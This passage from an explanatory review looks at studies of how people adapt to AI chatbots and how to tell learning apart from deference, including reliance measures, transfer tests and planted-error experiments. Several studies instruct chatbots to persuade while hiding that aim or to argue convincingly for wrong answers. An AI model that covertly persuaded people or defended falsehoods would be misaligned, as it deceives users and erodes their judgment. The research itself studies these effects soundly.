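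Showing that a user has adapted is harder. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) points out that a user's message may resemble the chatbot's previous reply only because the chatbot had already copied the user. In 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, the study compared the mix of function words in each message with that in the partner's previous message and in a random message from another conversation. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix, the chatbot's messages were 0.068 more similar to the real partner's messages than to the random ones, and the user's were 0.037 more similar.

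The two sides also adapted at different times. The chatbot's extra similarity was 0.171 in its first reply, then fell to a lower level and stayed there, while the user's grew by about 0.004 per message. This growth came from pronouns, as users moved toward GPT-4o's sparing use of "I" and moderate use of "you".

Measuring both directions doesn't fully solve the problem that Chen and colleagues identified. If the chatbot copies the style of a user's first message and she writes her second in the same style, the second will resemble the chatbot's reply although she hasn't changed. As with the ratings of trams and buses, researchers need to compare her writing with her own earlier writing. The gradual growth in similarity is better evidence that users moved, since the chatbot's side of the measurement stayed flat over the same period. But people on the telephone also say "I" less as a conversation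 goes on, so some of the change would probably have happened with any partner. The change was also small, and similarity rose in only 50.2% of the conversations.

Blevins found no consistent rise in the turn-by-turn score as conversations went on. The two results are compatible, because a user who responds to the chatbot's wording to the same degree in every message could still drift steadily toward its style.

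*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* covers far more conversations, 148,484 from mainland China and Hong Kong. About 77% converged in meaning, but about 57% diverged in language. The study describes the accommodation as asymmetric and led by the AI. These results are easy to reconcile with the others, because a chatbot can reuse a user's nouns while the two styles become less alike. This could happen if the user's requests shrink to "shorter, please" and the chatbot keeps writing full paragraphs. Convergence in meaning doesn't imply agreement. If a person and a chatbot argue about whether a tram line will open on time, both are writing about tram lines, and a measure of meaning may count that as similarity.

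How much people adapt may depend on what they think of their partner. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes experiments in which people adapted their language more to a child or a non-native speaker than to a native-speaking adult. Older experiments found that people also adapted more to computers, which the paper attributes to a belief that computers were limited. That belief has faded, and in a 2025 experiment on spoken dialogue, people matched their partner's sentence structures less when they thought the partner was artificial.

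Chat logs don't show whether people keep the new habits afterwards. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found "delves" and similar words up to 28 times more common than expected in biomedical abstracts, but chatbots may have written some of those words. They also cite an experiment in which users' self-descriptions moved toward the personality a chatbot displayed, and moved further in longer conversations. This shift is closer to a change in concepts, but the researchers measured it during the conversation.

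### Who steers a shared story

Someone who writes with an AI might keep her own vocabulary but let the AI decide what happens next. *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in short stories that two partners took turns writing. It compared 97 stories by a person and a model, 36 by two people and 80 by two copies of the same model. Every writer had the same instructions. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

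The measures rest on surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability that a separate language model gives to each word or piece of a word. An expected word has a low surprisal and an unexpected one a high surprisal. Fundal and colleagues averaged it over each turn and defined three quantities:

- Novelty is a turn's surprisal given the story so far, minus its surprisal with no context.
- Transience is the next turn's surprisal given the story including this turn, minus its surprisal when this turn is left out.
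- Resonance is novelty minus transience.

Novelty is usually negative, because the story so far makes most turns easier to predict. A value nearer to zero means the earlier text helped less in predicting the turn. Suppose a writer introduces a dragon, and the turn's surprisal is 6 bits with no context and 5 given the story, so its novelty is −1. If the partner then writes about the dragon, that reply might have a surprisal of 4 bits without the dragon turn and 2.5 with it, so the transience is −1.5 and the resonance is 0.5. Resonance is high when a turn is unexpected and the partner takes it up.

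In the mixed pairs, people's turns had higher average novelty than the models' (−1.82 versus −2.65). The story so far accounted for 30% of the surprisal of a person's turn and 53% of a model's. People's turns also had higher resonance (−0.80 versus −2.07). Fundal and colleagues conclude that people tend to introduce material and models tend to elaborate on it.

To measure uptake, they calculated by what percentage each turn reduced the surprisal of the next.

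| Writer of the turn | Writer of the next turn | Uptake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Model | 30.0% |
| Model | Person | 12.0% |
| Person | Person | 17.2% |
| Model | Model | 38.4% |

Uptake depended mostly on whether a person or a model wrote the next turn. Models took up 30% to 38% of what came before them and people 12% to 17%, whoever their partner was. Models responded more strongly to other models than to people. So people's greater influence in the mixed pairs seems to come mainly from models readily taking up what a partner says, and less from anything special about people's contributions.

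Text by language models is generally easier for another language model to predict, which could explain some of these differences. To check, the researchers paired turns with the context of a different story chosen at random. Nearly all of the predictability disappeared, but people and models still differed in how much they drew on the real story. The models also followed the emotional tone of a person's last turn more closely than people followed the tone of a model's last turn.

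Even so, partners in mixed pairs did not write more alike than partners in the other pairs. Neighbouring turns in their stories were further apart in meaning (0.316) than those in stories by two models (0.296) or two people (0.287). One side can therefore adapt a great deal and still write differently from the other. The participants were mostly students at one Danish university. The stories were also short, and longer collaborations might look different.

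### Limiting how far each side may shift

A designer who wants both sides to adapt may still want to stop either from changing too much. BiCA, the training method that Li and Song propose, sets a separate budget for each side. It measures change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If a policy used to turn left half the time and now does so 80% of the time, the divergence from its old behaviour is

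0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

The training objective then includes the penalty

λ(AI) × max(0, *D*(AI) − τ(AI)) + λ(human) × max(0, *D*(human) − τ(human)),

where *D* is a side's divergence from its starting policy and τ is its budget. With a budget of 0.1, the policy above would pay for the excess of 0.09. Changes within the budget cost nothing. If a side keeps exceeding its budget, its λ rises and the penalty becomes harsher. Because the method compares each side with its own past, it records who moved as well as how close they are.

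Li and Song tested BiCA only with simulated human partners. In their main task, an AI that can see a small part of a grid has to reach a goal with help from a partner that sees the whole grid. The partner is a neural network that exchanges simple signals with the AI, makes occasional errors, and sometimes updates its signals in response to messages. Pairs trained with BiCA reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted.

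That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of mutual adaptation, because the version in which only the AI adapted also lacked BiCA's tutor and its method for matching the two sides' internal representations. BiCA's high scores for matched representations are unsurprising, since training directly rewarded the match. In further tests that varied individual settings, the best success rate was only 15.6%, which makes the main reported figure hard to interpret. Looser budgets worked better than tight ones in those tests, so limiting change may reduce performance.

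Applying the second budget to real people would be difficult. A training algorithm can adjust a simulated person's policy directly, but with a real person it could only change what the AI shows her and then estimate how far she has moved. Li and Song also acknowledge that a formula can't settle how much influence over people's thinking is appropriate.

### When the people are the ones who move

People can also learn concepts from an AI that doesn't adapt to them. AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

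The researchers represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. They looked for directions that separated the sequence of moves AlphaZero rated best from worse sequences it had evaluated. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions. They also required that patterns from AlphaZero's own games describe the concept better than patterns from human games, as a sign that it might be new to people.

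Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, but with no name or explanation for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts without help, as a test of transfer.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after, on new puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
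| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. AlphaZero stayed the same, so all the convergence came from the grandmasters. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the changes across the thirteen concepts imply at least 0.3, so the average gain is less certain than it appears.

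One concept involved provoking a weakness before exploiting it. In one position a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn's new position exposed the opposing king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

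The experiment had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues concede that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think top players do this anyway. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions would help separate the two explanations. The scoring also counted only AlphaZero's move as correct, so it measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than strength of play.

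*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the final test the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. The researchers suspect that the grandmasters had learned the idea but trusted more familiar strategies. If so, the scores understate how far their concepts had moved.

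## What separates learning from deference in the data?

The grandmasters took their final test on new puzzles, without AlphaZero, because agreeing with its moves on the old puzzles would have given very little evidence of learning. The same is true when someone ends a conversation closer to an AI's view. In the tram example, a person who learned and a person who deferred could both go from 30 to 50.

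The size of a change in belief doesn't distinguish learning from deference. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) contrasts the view that an authoritative AI's output should replace a person's own reasons with the view that it should count as one reason among many. If someone's confidence in a claim is 30 out of 100 and a chatbot's is 80, she would move to 80 if she let its answer replace her own reasons, and she might stop at 50 if she added it to what she already knew. But a good argument could also move a learner to either number.

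Researchers therefore need further tests. They can check whether people are more likely to adopt the AI's belief when it is correct, whether the belief depends on the reasons given or on the fact that the AI gave them, whether it lasts, whether it carries over to new questions, and whether the person can explain and revise it. Each of these tests can mislead when used alone.

### Does the belief follow the AI's accuracy?

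A person who weighs an AI's advice should accept it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into two measures for questions that have a correct answer. Like the weight of advice, both compare the person's answers before and after the advice.

Relative AI reliance = (times the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one) / (times the person began wrong and the AI was right)

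Relative self-reliance = (times the person kept a right answer against wrong advice) / (times the person began right and the AI was wrong)

Suppose Ana and Ben each predict whether 100 tram lines will open on time, and each disagrees with the chatbot about 40 of them. The chatbot is right about 30 of those 40 and wrong about 10.

| | Switched to the chatbot's right answer | Kept a right answer against the chatbot | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
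| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 24 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 24 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Ana follows 80% of a chatbot's right advice and 80% of its wrong advice. Ben follows 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. Neither of the two measures means much alone, since someone who ignores all advice has perfect self-reliance. Adding them and subtracting 1 gives the rate of following right advice minus the rate of following wrong advice, which is 0 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applied the measures to advice from language models, instead divides the first rate by the second, giving 1 for Ana and 4 for Ben.

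Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who sorted 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was right half the time. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance did not differ significantly, at 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it.

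People who saw only the verdict rejected 71.9% of the wrong advice and 70.4% of the right advice, so they hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers nevertheless took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With the highlighting, people followed 38.9% of right advice and 30.5% of wrong advice, a gap of about 8 points instead of 1.5. The larger gap could be a real improvement or chance, since each of the four percentages has a standard error of about 3 points. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, which suggests a general pull toward the AI.

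Ben could score well without learning anything about trams. If he knows the chatbot is unreliable about projects abroad, he can ignore it on those and defer to it on the rest. A careful person can also score badly. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to spot, from random ones, which they can't. If all of an AI's errors are random and it is more accurate than the person using it, her best policy is to follow it every time, which gives her a relative self-reliance of zero.

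The measures leave out every case where the first answer matches the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from those cases. The measures therefore miss people who already agreed with the AI and became more certain, the largest group in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Asking for a first answer may also anchor people to it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest this could explain why their participants followed so little of the right advice.

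In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used an older definition of over-reliance. Under that definition, someone who starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer as advice and keeps it has over-relied on the AI, although the advice may have had no effect on her.

### Does it depend on the reasons or on the source?

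Researchers can show people the same message under different labels. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) did this with 1,601 Americans, who read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

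That result is weak evidence against the idea that people followed the label. Both labels described the writer as an expert, and people who read a polished message without a label may have assumed the same. A label can also have no effect because people already know the information on it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a conversation had about the same effect with an AI label (13.1 points) as without one (12.6), but 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

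A third group in that experiment also saw the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for a particular policy and to hide that aim. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points, although the chatbot was the same, so information about the source can matter a great deal. This doesn't show that the other groups were deferring, because a chatbot told to argue for one side will probably leave out evidence for the other, which is a good reason to give its arguments less weight.

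A more direct test is to keep the source the same and change the reasons it gives. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, with 1,290 participants, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 10.9 points when the AI argued against it in the usual way. When the AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, even though the AI still said that the theory was false. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, the effect grew by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, but people with fairly low trust still moved 10.7 points more than controls.

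So most of that change depended on the AI giving reasons. But people may have accepted those reasons on trust, since few can check a claim about the melting point of steel in the middle of a chat. Someone can defer to a chatbot about a fact and then reason from it to her own conclusion. To separate deference from reasoning, researchers could replace sound arguments with flawed ones of the same length and tone. A person who weighs the arguments should move less when they are flawed.

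Using the AI's explanation is also different from checking the evidence behind it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on the AI more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These are correlations, so they don't show whether checking evidence made people more independent or independent people checked more evidence.

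### Does it last?

Asking people again after a few days can expose the outward compliance that Kelman studied, but it doesn't reliably distinguish learning from deference. A person who accepted 50% on the chatbot's word may remember the number for months and eventually forget where it came from. She has little reason to reconsider it unless she meets contrary evidence. Someone who understood the argument may still forget it and drift back to her old view. The lasting effects in some persuasion trials therefore rule out mere politeness, but they could reflect either learning or deference.

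### Does it carry over to new questions?

Transfer tests like the one the grandmasters took can separate groups that performed similarly with help. In *AIfred* (2026), people scored 7.3 out of 10 on a maths problem with help from ChatGPT and 6.7 with help from a desk robot. On a second problem without help, the ChatGPT group scored 4.4 and the robot group scored 7.0. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that, among 97 people who played a board game, those who did better with an AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31).

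In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) used transfer tests to measure whether talking to an AI teaches people to spot fake news. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 passed the attention checks and completed all three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake (two of each), discussed these items with GPT-4o, and judged them again. GPT-4o could search the web and had instructions to persuade participants of the right answer. Each session ended with participants judging new items alone.

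| What Rani and colleagues compared | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Same items, after discussion versus before | +22.4 in week 0, +15.3 in week 2, +26.1 in week 4 |
| New items straight after using the AI, week 4 versus week 0 | −15.3 (*p* < 0.001) |
| New items at the start of a session, week 4 versus week 0 | −6.8 (95% confidence interval −15.3 to 1.7) |

The AI clearly helped with the items people discussed. When participants began a conversation with a wrong answer, they changed it 81% of the time, and when they began with a right answer, they kept it 99% of the time. The researchers had started with 55 items and removed the six that the AI misjudged, so these figures can't show whether anyone would have resisted wrong advice.

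The last row of the table is the best evidence about lasting skill, because its judgments in weeks 2 and 4 came two weeks after people had last used the AI in the study. If the items were equally hard each time, the confidence interval is consistent with at most a small improvement. It also includes zero, so it doesn't show that people got worse.

Accuracy straight after using the AI fell by 15.3 points, almost entirely because of fake items, while accuracy at the start of sessions fell by 6.8 points over the same period. That leaves 8.5 points specific to judgments made just after using the AI. Rani and colleagues suggest short-term dependence or mental fatigue as explanations, since accuracy partly recovered between sessions. But the study had no group that did the same tasks without an AI, so boredom or harder items could have contributed to both declines. The paper's title says that the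 dialogues "build no lasting discernment skills", which the results support better than the paper's claim that AI may degrade people's abilities.

People's own accounts of learning were a poor guide to whether they had learned. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as starting out sceptical and growing more confident that the AI was teaching them, but accuracy across the sample did not improve. The AI's use of guiding questions was correlated with better accuracy on new fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). However, the researchers examined many strategies and this result was barely significant (*p* = 0.047), so it is best treated as an idea for another experiment.

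### A protocol for epistemic transfer

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a design with the missing comparisons. It defines epistemic transfer as the effect of earlier AI-assisted fact-checking, compared with some other activity, on how well people later judge new claims without AI. The later test should follow a delay, such as one or two weeks, so that it measures more than what is fresh in people's minds.

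The protocol randomly assigns people to four kinds of practice. One group uses an AI that gives its verdict immediately. Another uses an AI that shows evidence and asks for the person's judgment before giving the same verdict. A third checks similar claims without AI, and a fourth spends the time on something unrelated. Researchers then calculate two quantities:

Epistemic Transfer Effect = delayed accuracy after practice with AI − delayed accuracy after the comparison activity

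Tool-Removal Cost = current accuracy with the AI − current accuracy without it

To measure the Tool-Removal Cost, researchers give people who practised with AI further claims and randomly vary whether the AI is available. A large Tool-Removal Cost doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill, because it would be large for a very good tool even if its users had also learned a lot.

In Trattner's example, people who practised with AI and people who practised without it both later judge 70% of new claims correctly. Those who did something unrelated score 60%. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is 0 compared with ordinary practice and 10 points compared with no practice, so people who practised with AI did learn something. If having the AI also raises current accuracy by 20 points, Trattner calls the pattern "verification on loan" relative to ordinary practice, because the tool helps now but leaves people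 no better at judging claims than practice alone would have.

To call two groups equal, researchers have to choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then show that the plausible range for the difference lies within that margin. A non-significant difference alone does not show this.

Trattner's study of health claims illustrates the difficulties. It randomly assigned 552 US adults to practice with one of the two AI designs or with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without AI. The difference between the two AI designs was inconclusive (*p* = 0.052), and so was a test of whether they were equivalent to within five points. Immediately after practice, people had been 19 to 28 points more accurate with the AI than without it, but the claims with AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the gap. Every group practiced,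 so the study couldn't measure how much anyone had learned.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. The help may have caused this, but people who were struggling or less motivated may also have asked for more of it.

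Someone can fail a transfer test without having deferred. If she learns that a contractor has announced a delay on one tram line, she has a good reason to change her forecast for that line but no better way to forecast others. The test must therefore use new items to which her reasons apply. She can also pass after deferring, because a rule such as "half of such lines open late" may help with new forecasts even if she accepted it only because the chatbot said so.

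### Can the person explain the belief and revise it?

Learners should be able to say why they hold a belief. *Agentivism* (Yan and Gašević, 2026) proposes judging learning by what people can later explain, justify, adapt and transfer with less support. Right after a conversation, a person can repeat the chatbot's words without understanding them, so it is better to wait a few days and ask something the chatbot didn't cover, such as whether the argument about new tram lines also applies to an extension of an old one.

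Researchers can also remove one of the belief's supports and check whether the belief changes. Suppose a person raised her forecast that a transport line would open on time from 30% to 50% because the chatbot quoted a transport agency's figure that half of such lines do, which she later confirmed on the agency's website. If the agency corrects the figure to 30%, her forecast should fall. Someone who just accepted the chatbot's 50% forecast has less reason to react to the correction, and may not remember the figure. But if both people learn that the chatbot is unreliable about transport, the one who accepted its forecast should move back toward 30%, while the one who checked the figure should mostly stay at 50%. A person who took the figure on trust and reasoned from it should react both to the correction and to news that the chatbot is unreliable.

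People who learned can fail this test. A chess player may recognise a strong move without being able to explain it. Rani and colleagues also note in their review of earlier research that false claims often continue to influence people's reasoning after a retraction, so someone who doesn't revise a belief may still have relied on the original reason for it.

### Is "belief offloading" different from learning by being told?

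Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, offer a definition of one worrying kind of dependence. They say that a person offloads a belief onto an AI when an interaction meets three conditions:

- Uptake: the AI's output is a non-trivial cause of the person adopting the belief.
- Formation: the person endorses the belief, reasons with it or acts on it.
- Integration: the person's later reasoning and actions stay in line with what the AI originally said.

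A student who learns a proof from a chatbot can meet all three conditions for offloading, even if she can reproduce every step and would notice an error. The chatbot caused her to believe the theorem, she uses it in her work, and she still believes it a year later. The definition treats persistence as a sign of offloading because integration requires a belief to last, but teachers also hope that what their students learn will last.

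Guingrich and colleagues argue that uptake separates offloading from testimony, which is what philosophers call learning by being told. They say a human witness passes on a belief held elsewhere, whereas an AI generates or frames a claim in a way the person would not have come up with alone. This distinction misclassifies some cases. A doctor who combines a patient's test results into a diagnosis also produces a claim the patient could not have reached alone, and a chatbot that gives the boiling point of ethanol passes on what many people already believe.

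The paper's own example points to a better distinction. A newcomer to Cambridge asks an AI where to shop, goes to the expensive supermarket it recommends, and gradually becomes a regular there. In the version the paper doesn't count as offloading, the AI describes the prices and quality at two shops, and the newcomer picks the cheaper one. The AI's output could cause a lasting belief about where to shop in both versions, but only the second newcomer compared the options using her own priorities.

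Elsewhere in the paper, Guingrich and colleagues come closer to this when they describe offloading as endorsing a claim primarily because an AI endorsed it. Adding that to the three conditions would exclude the student with the proof. It would also make offloading a lasting form of deference. Researchers could look for it by discrediting the AI and seeing whether the belief survives.

### What each explanation predicts

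The table describes pure cases. Many real changes of belief are mixtures, such as accepting a fact on trust and then reasoning from it.

| Test | Learning | Deference | Mere compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the belief follow the AI's accuracy? | The person follows right advice more often than wrong advice, if the errors are detectable | The person follows both about equally, unless she knows where the AI tends to fail | Stated answers follow the AI's output, and private beliefs don't change |
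| Does it depend on the reasons or on the source? | Better arguments produce more change | Trust in the source matters more than the quality of the arguments | The change depends on who will see the answer |
| Does it last? | Usually, unless the person forgets the reasons or meets new evidence | It can last, especially if nothing prompts the person to reconsider | It disappears when the pressure does |
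| Does it carry over to new questions without the AI? | Yes, where the same reasons or skills apply | Usually not, unless the person adopted a general rule on trust | No |
| Can the person explain and revise it? | She can give reasons and revises when they fail | She points to the AI or repeats its words, and revises when she stops trusting it | She returns to her original view in private |

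## How often do people follow an AI that is wrong?

The clearest way to detect deference is to plant errors in the AI's answers. When the AI is right, people who check its reasoning and people who copy it both end up with the right answer. Moving toward a wrong answer that the person could have caught suggests deference rather than learning.

One such error doesn't prove deference, though, because the person may have weighed a false argument carefully and got it wrong.

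Researchers who study automation bias distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The person in the tram example makes an error of commission if she accepts the chatbot's 80 despite the contractor's letter announcing a delay. She makes an error of omission if she relies on the chatbot to watch for bad news, it misses the announcement, and she never looks at her post. Most chatbot experiments test commission, because the chatbot always gives an answer. Omissions are harder to detect with before-and-after ratings because the person's belief doesn't change.

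### Puzzles with a planted wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Anyone who doubts an answer can check it in a few seconds, which makes these puzzles a good test of automation bias.

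The three experiments involved 1,372 people, who each tried seven puzzles. Participants with access to the AI could choose to open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment (359 people), participants without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, about 25 points more, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, about 14 points less. These averages include the many puzzles for which people never opened the chat. When the AI was set to be wrong, people opened the chat for 53% of the puzzles. If access made no difference on the other puzzles, seeing a wrong answer lowered the share solved by about 27 points.

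In Shaw and Nave's study, people who consulted the AI gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. The second figure overstates the AI's influence, because the planted answer was the mistake people tend to make anyway, and more than half of the answers from people without the AI were wrong. Some of those who "followed" the AI would have given the same answer without it, but Shaw and Nave can't identify them because they didn't record answers before the chat. The fall in accuracy compared with people who had no AI is the better measure of its influence.

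Access to the AI also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They count a trial as surrender whenever someone consulted the AI and gave its wrong answer. Across all three experiments, this happened in 73.2% of the trials in which people consulted the AI and it was wrong. But they infer the lack of scrutiny from the answer, so someone who thought hard and found the AI's explanation convincing would also count as having surrendered.

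The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They did worse than people without a time limit, whether or not they had the AI, but those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% without a time limit).

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants were offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Among people who consulted the AI, these incentives and feedback raised the share who rejected its wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share who accepted its right answers from 87.6% to 92.2%.

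| Puzzles solved in the third experiment | Without incentives and feedback | With incentives and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People with incentives and feedback lost about 19 points when the AI was wrong, compared with about 12 points for the others. This difference could easily be chance, because the figures without AI come from a single puzzle per person. But the results don't show that incentives and feedback reduced the damage from a faulty AI. People who received them did better mainly because they solved more puzzles in every condition. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback.

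### Do people learn that an AI is unreliable?

Shaw and Nave mixed right and wrong answers at random, so their participants had no consistent track record to learn from. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave assistants different track records and measured what people did next.

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Each question had two possible answers, and people were right about half the time. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was instructed to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Over the first four conversations, a helpful adviser was always right, a mixed one was right half the time, and an unhelpful one was always wrong. In the fifth conversation, which was the test,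 the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The researchers warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. In the fifth and final conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded people 95% of the time, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose a question that the participant was very unsure about. They estimated the chance of switching at random as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence from 0 to 1, and this averaged 40%. The assistant was also right in about half of these conversations. When the helpful assistant was wrong, it still persuaded 96% of people.

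The second experiment (128 students) was the same except that the students never learned the right answers. The assistant's record then made no difference. The helpful, mixed and unhelpful assistants succeeded 90%, 88% and 89% of the time.

The third experiment, the most informative about planted errors, randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see a one-line hint naming an answer. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

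| | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

When participants got no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong all four times persuaded 48% of them to abandon an answer they had been nearly certain of. People hadn't learned to discount the unhelpful assistant, but they hadn't come to prefer it either, since the difference between 48% and the comparison figure of 38% was not significant.

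With feedback, people followed the previously helpful assistant far more than the unhelpful one. Jones and colleagues describe this as people calibrating their trust, and in a sense it is. But the helpful assistant was wrong this time, so the 67% who followed it made an error. Only 38% followed the same assistant without feedback, so confirming its good record seems to have made people more vulnerable to its first mistake. Feedback appears to build trust in a good adviser as well as destroy trust in a bad one, which complicates the researchers' conclusion that trust starts high and can only be lost.

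The hints come closest to measuring pure deference, because they gave people no reasons. Between 6% and 25% of people dropped a confident right answer for a bare hint, compared with 21% to 67% after a conversation. So more than half of the conversation's effect came from what the assistant said, rather than from an AI simply naming an answer. People who gave in during a conversation may have tried to evaluate the false physics and found it persuasive.

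People were less likely to let an AI talk them out of a right answer when they were more confident in it. Pooling conversations from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that this would happen 82% of the time if a person was 50% confident and 60% of the time if she was 90% confident.

In the experiment without feedback, participants reported that the unhelpful assistant was wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally. With feedback, they clearly recognised the unhelpful assistant's errors (5.6), but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

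GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, occasionally gave up its assigned position and conceded to the person, more often as a session went on. Across all the AI conversations, the assistants conceded in 8.0% of those where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they had to defend a true one. Nearly half of the concessions were on one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where the false answer is hard to defend without contradiction. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations. In real use, a chatbot is not instructed to defend a false answer, so people who push back might correct it more often than these figures suggest.

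### Compared with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser supported the answer people already had, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. The results below are from the final conversation, in which the adviser always disagreed.

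| Adviser | Success after a helpful record | Success after a mixed record | Success when right | Success when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 90% | 55% | 78% | 63% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% | 65% | 33% |

A wrong AI was therefore nearly twice as persuasive as a wrong person. Only the AI became more persuasive when it had a good record. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may consider past performance a better guide to future performance for a machine than for a person. Or the human advisers may have gained no influence from being right because they often couldn't explain why they were right.

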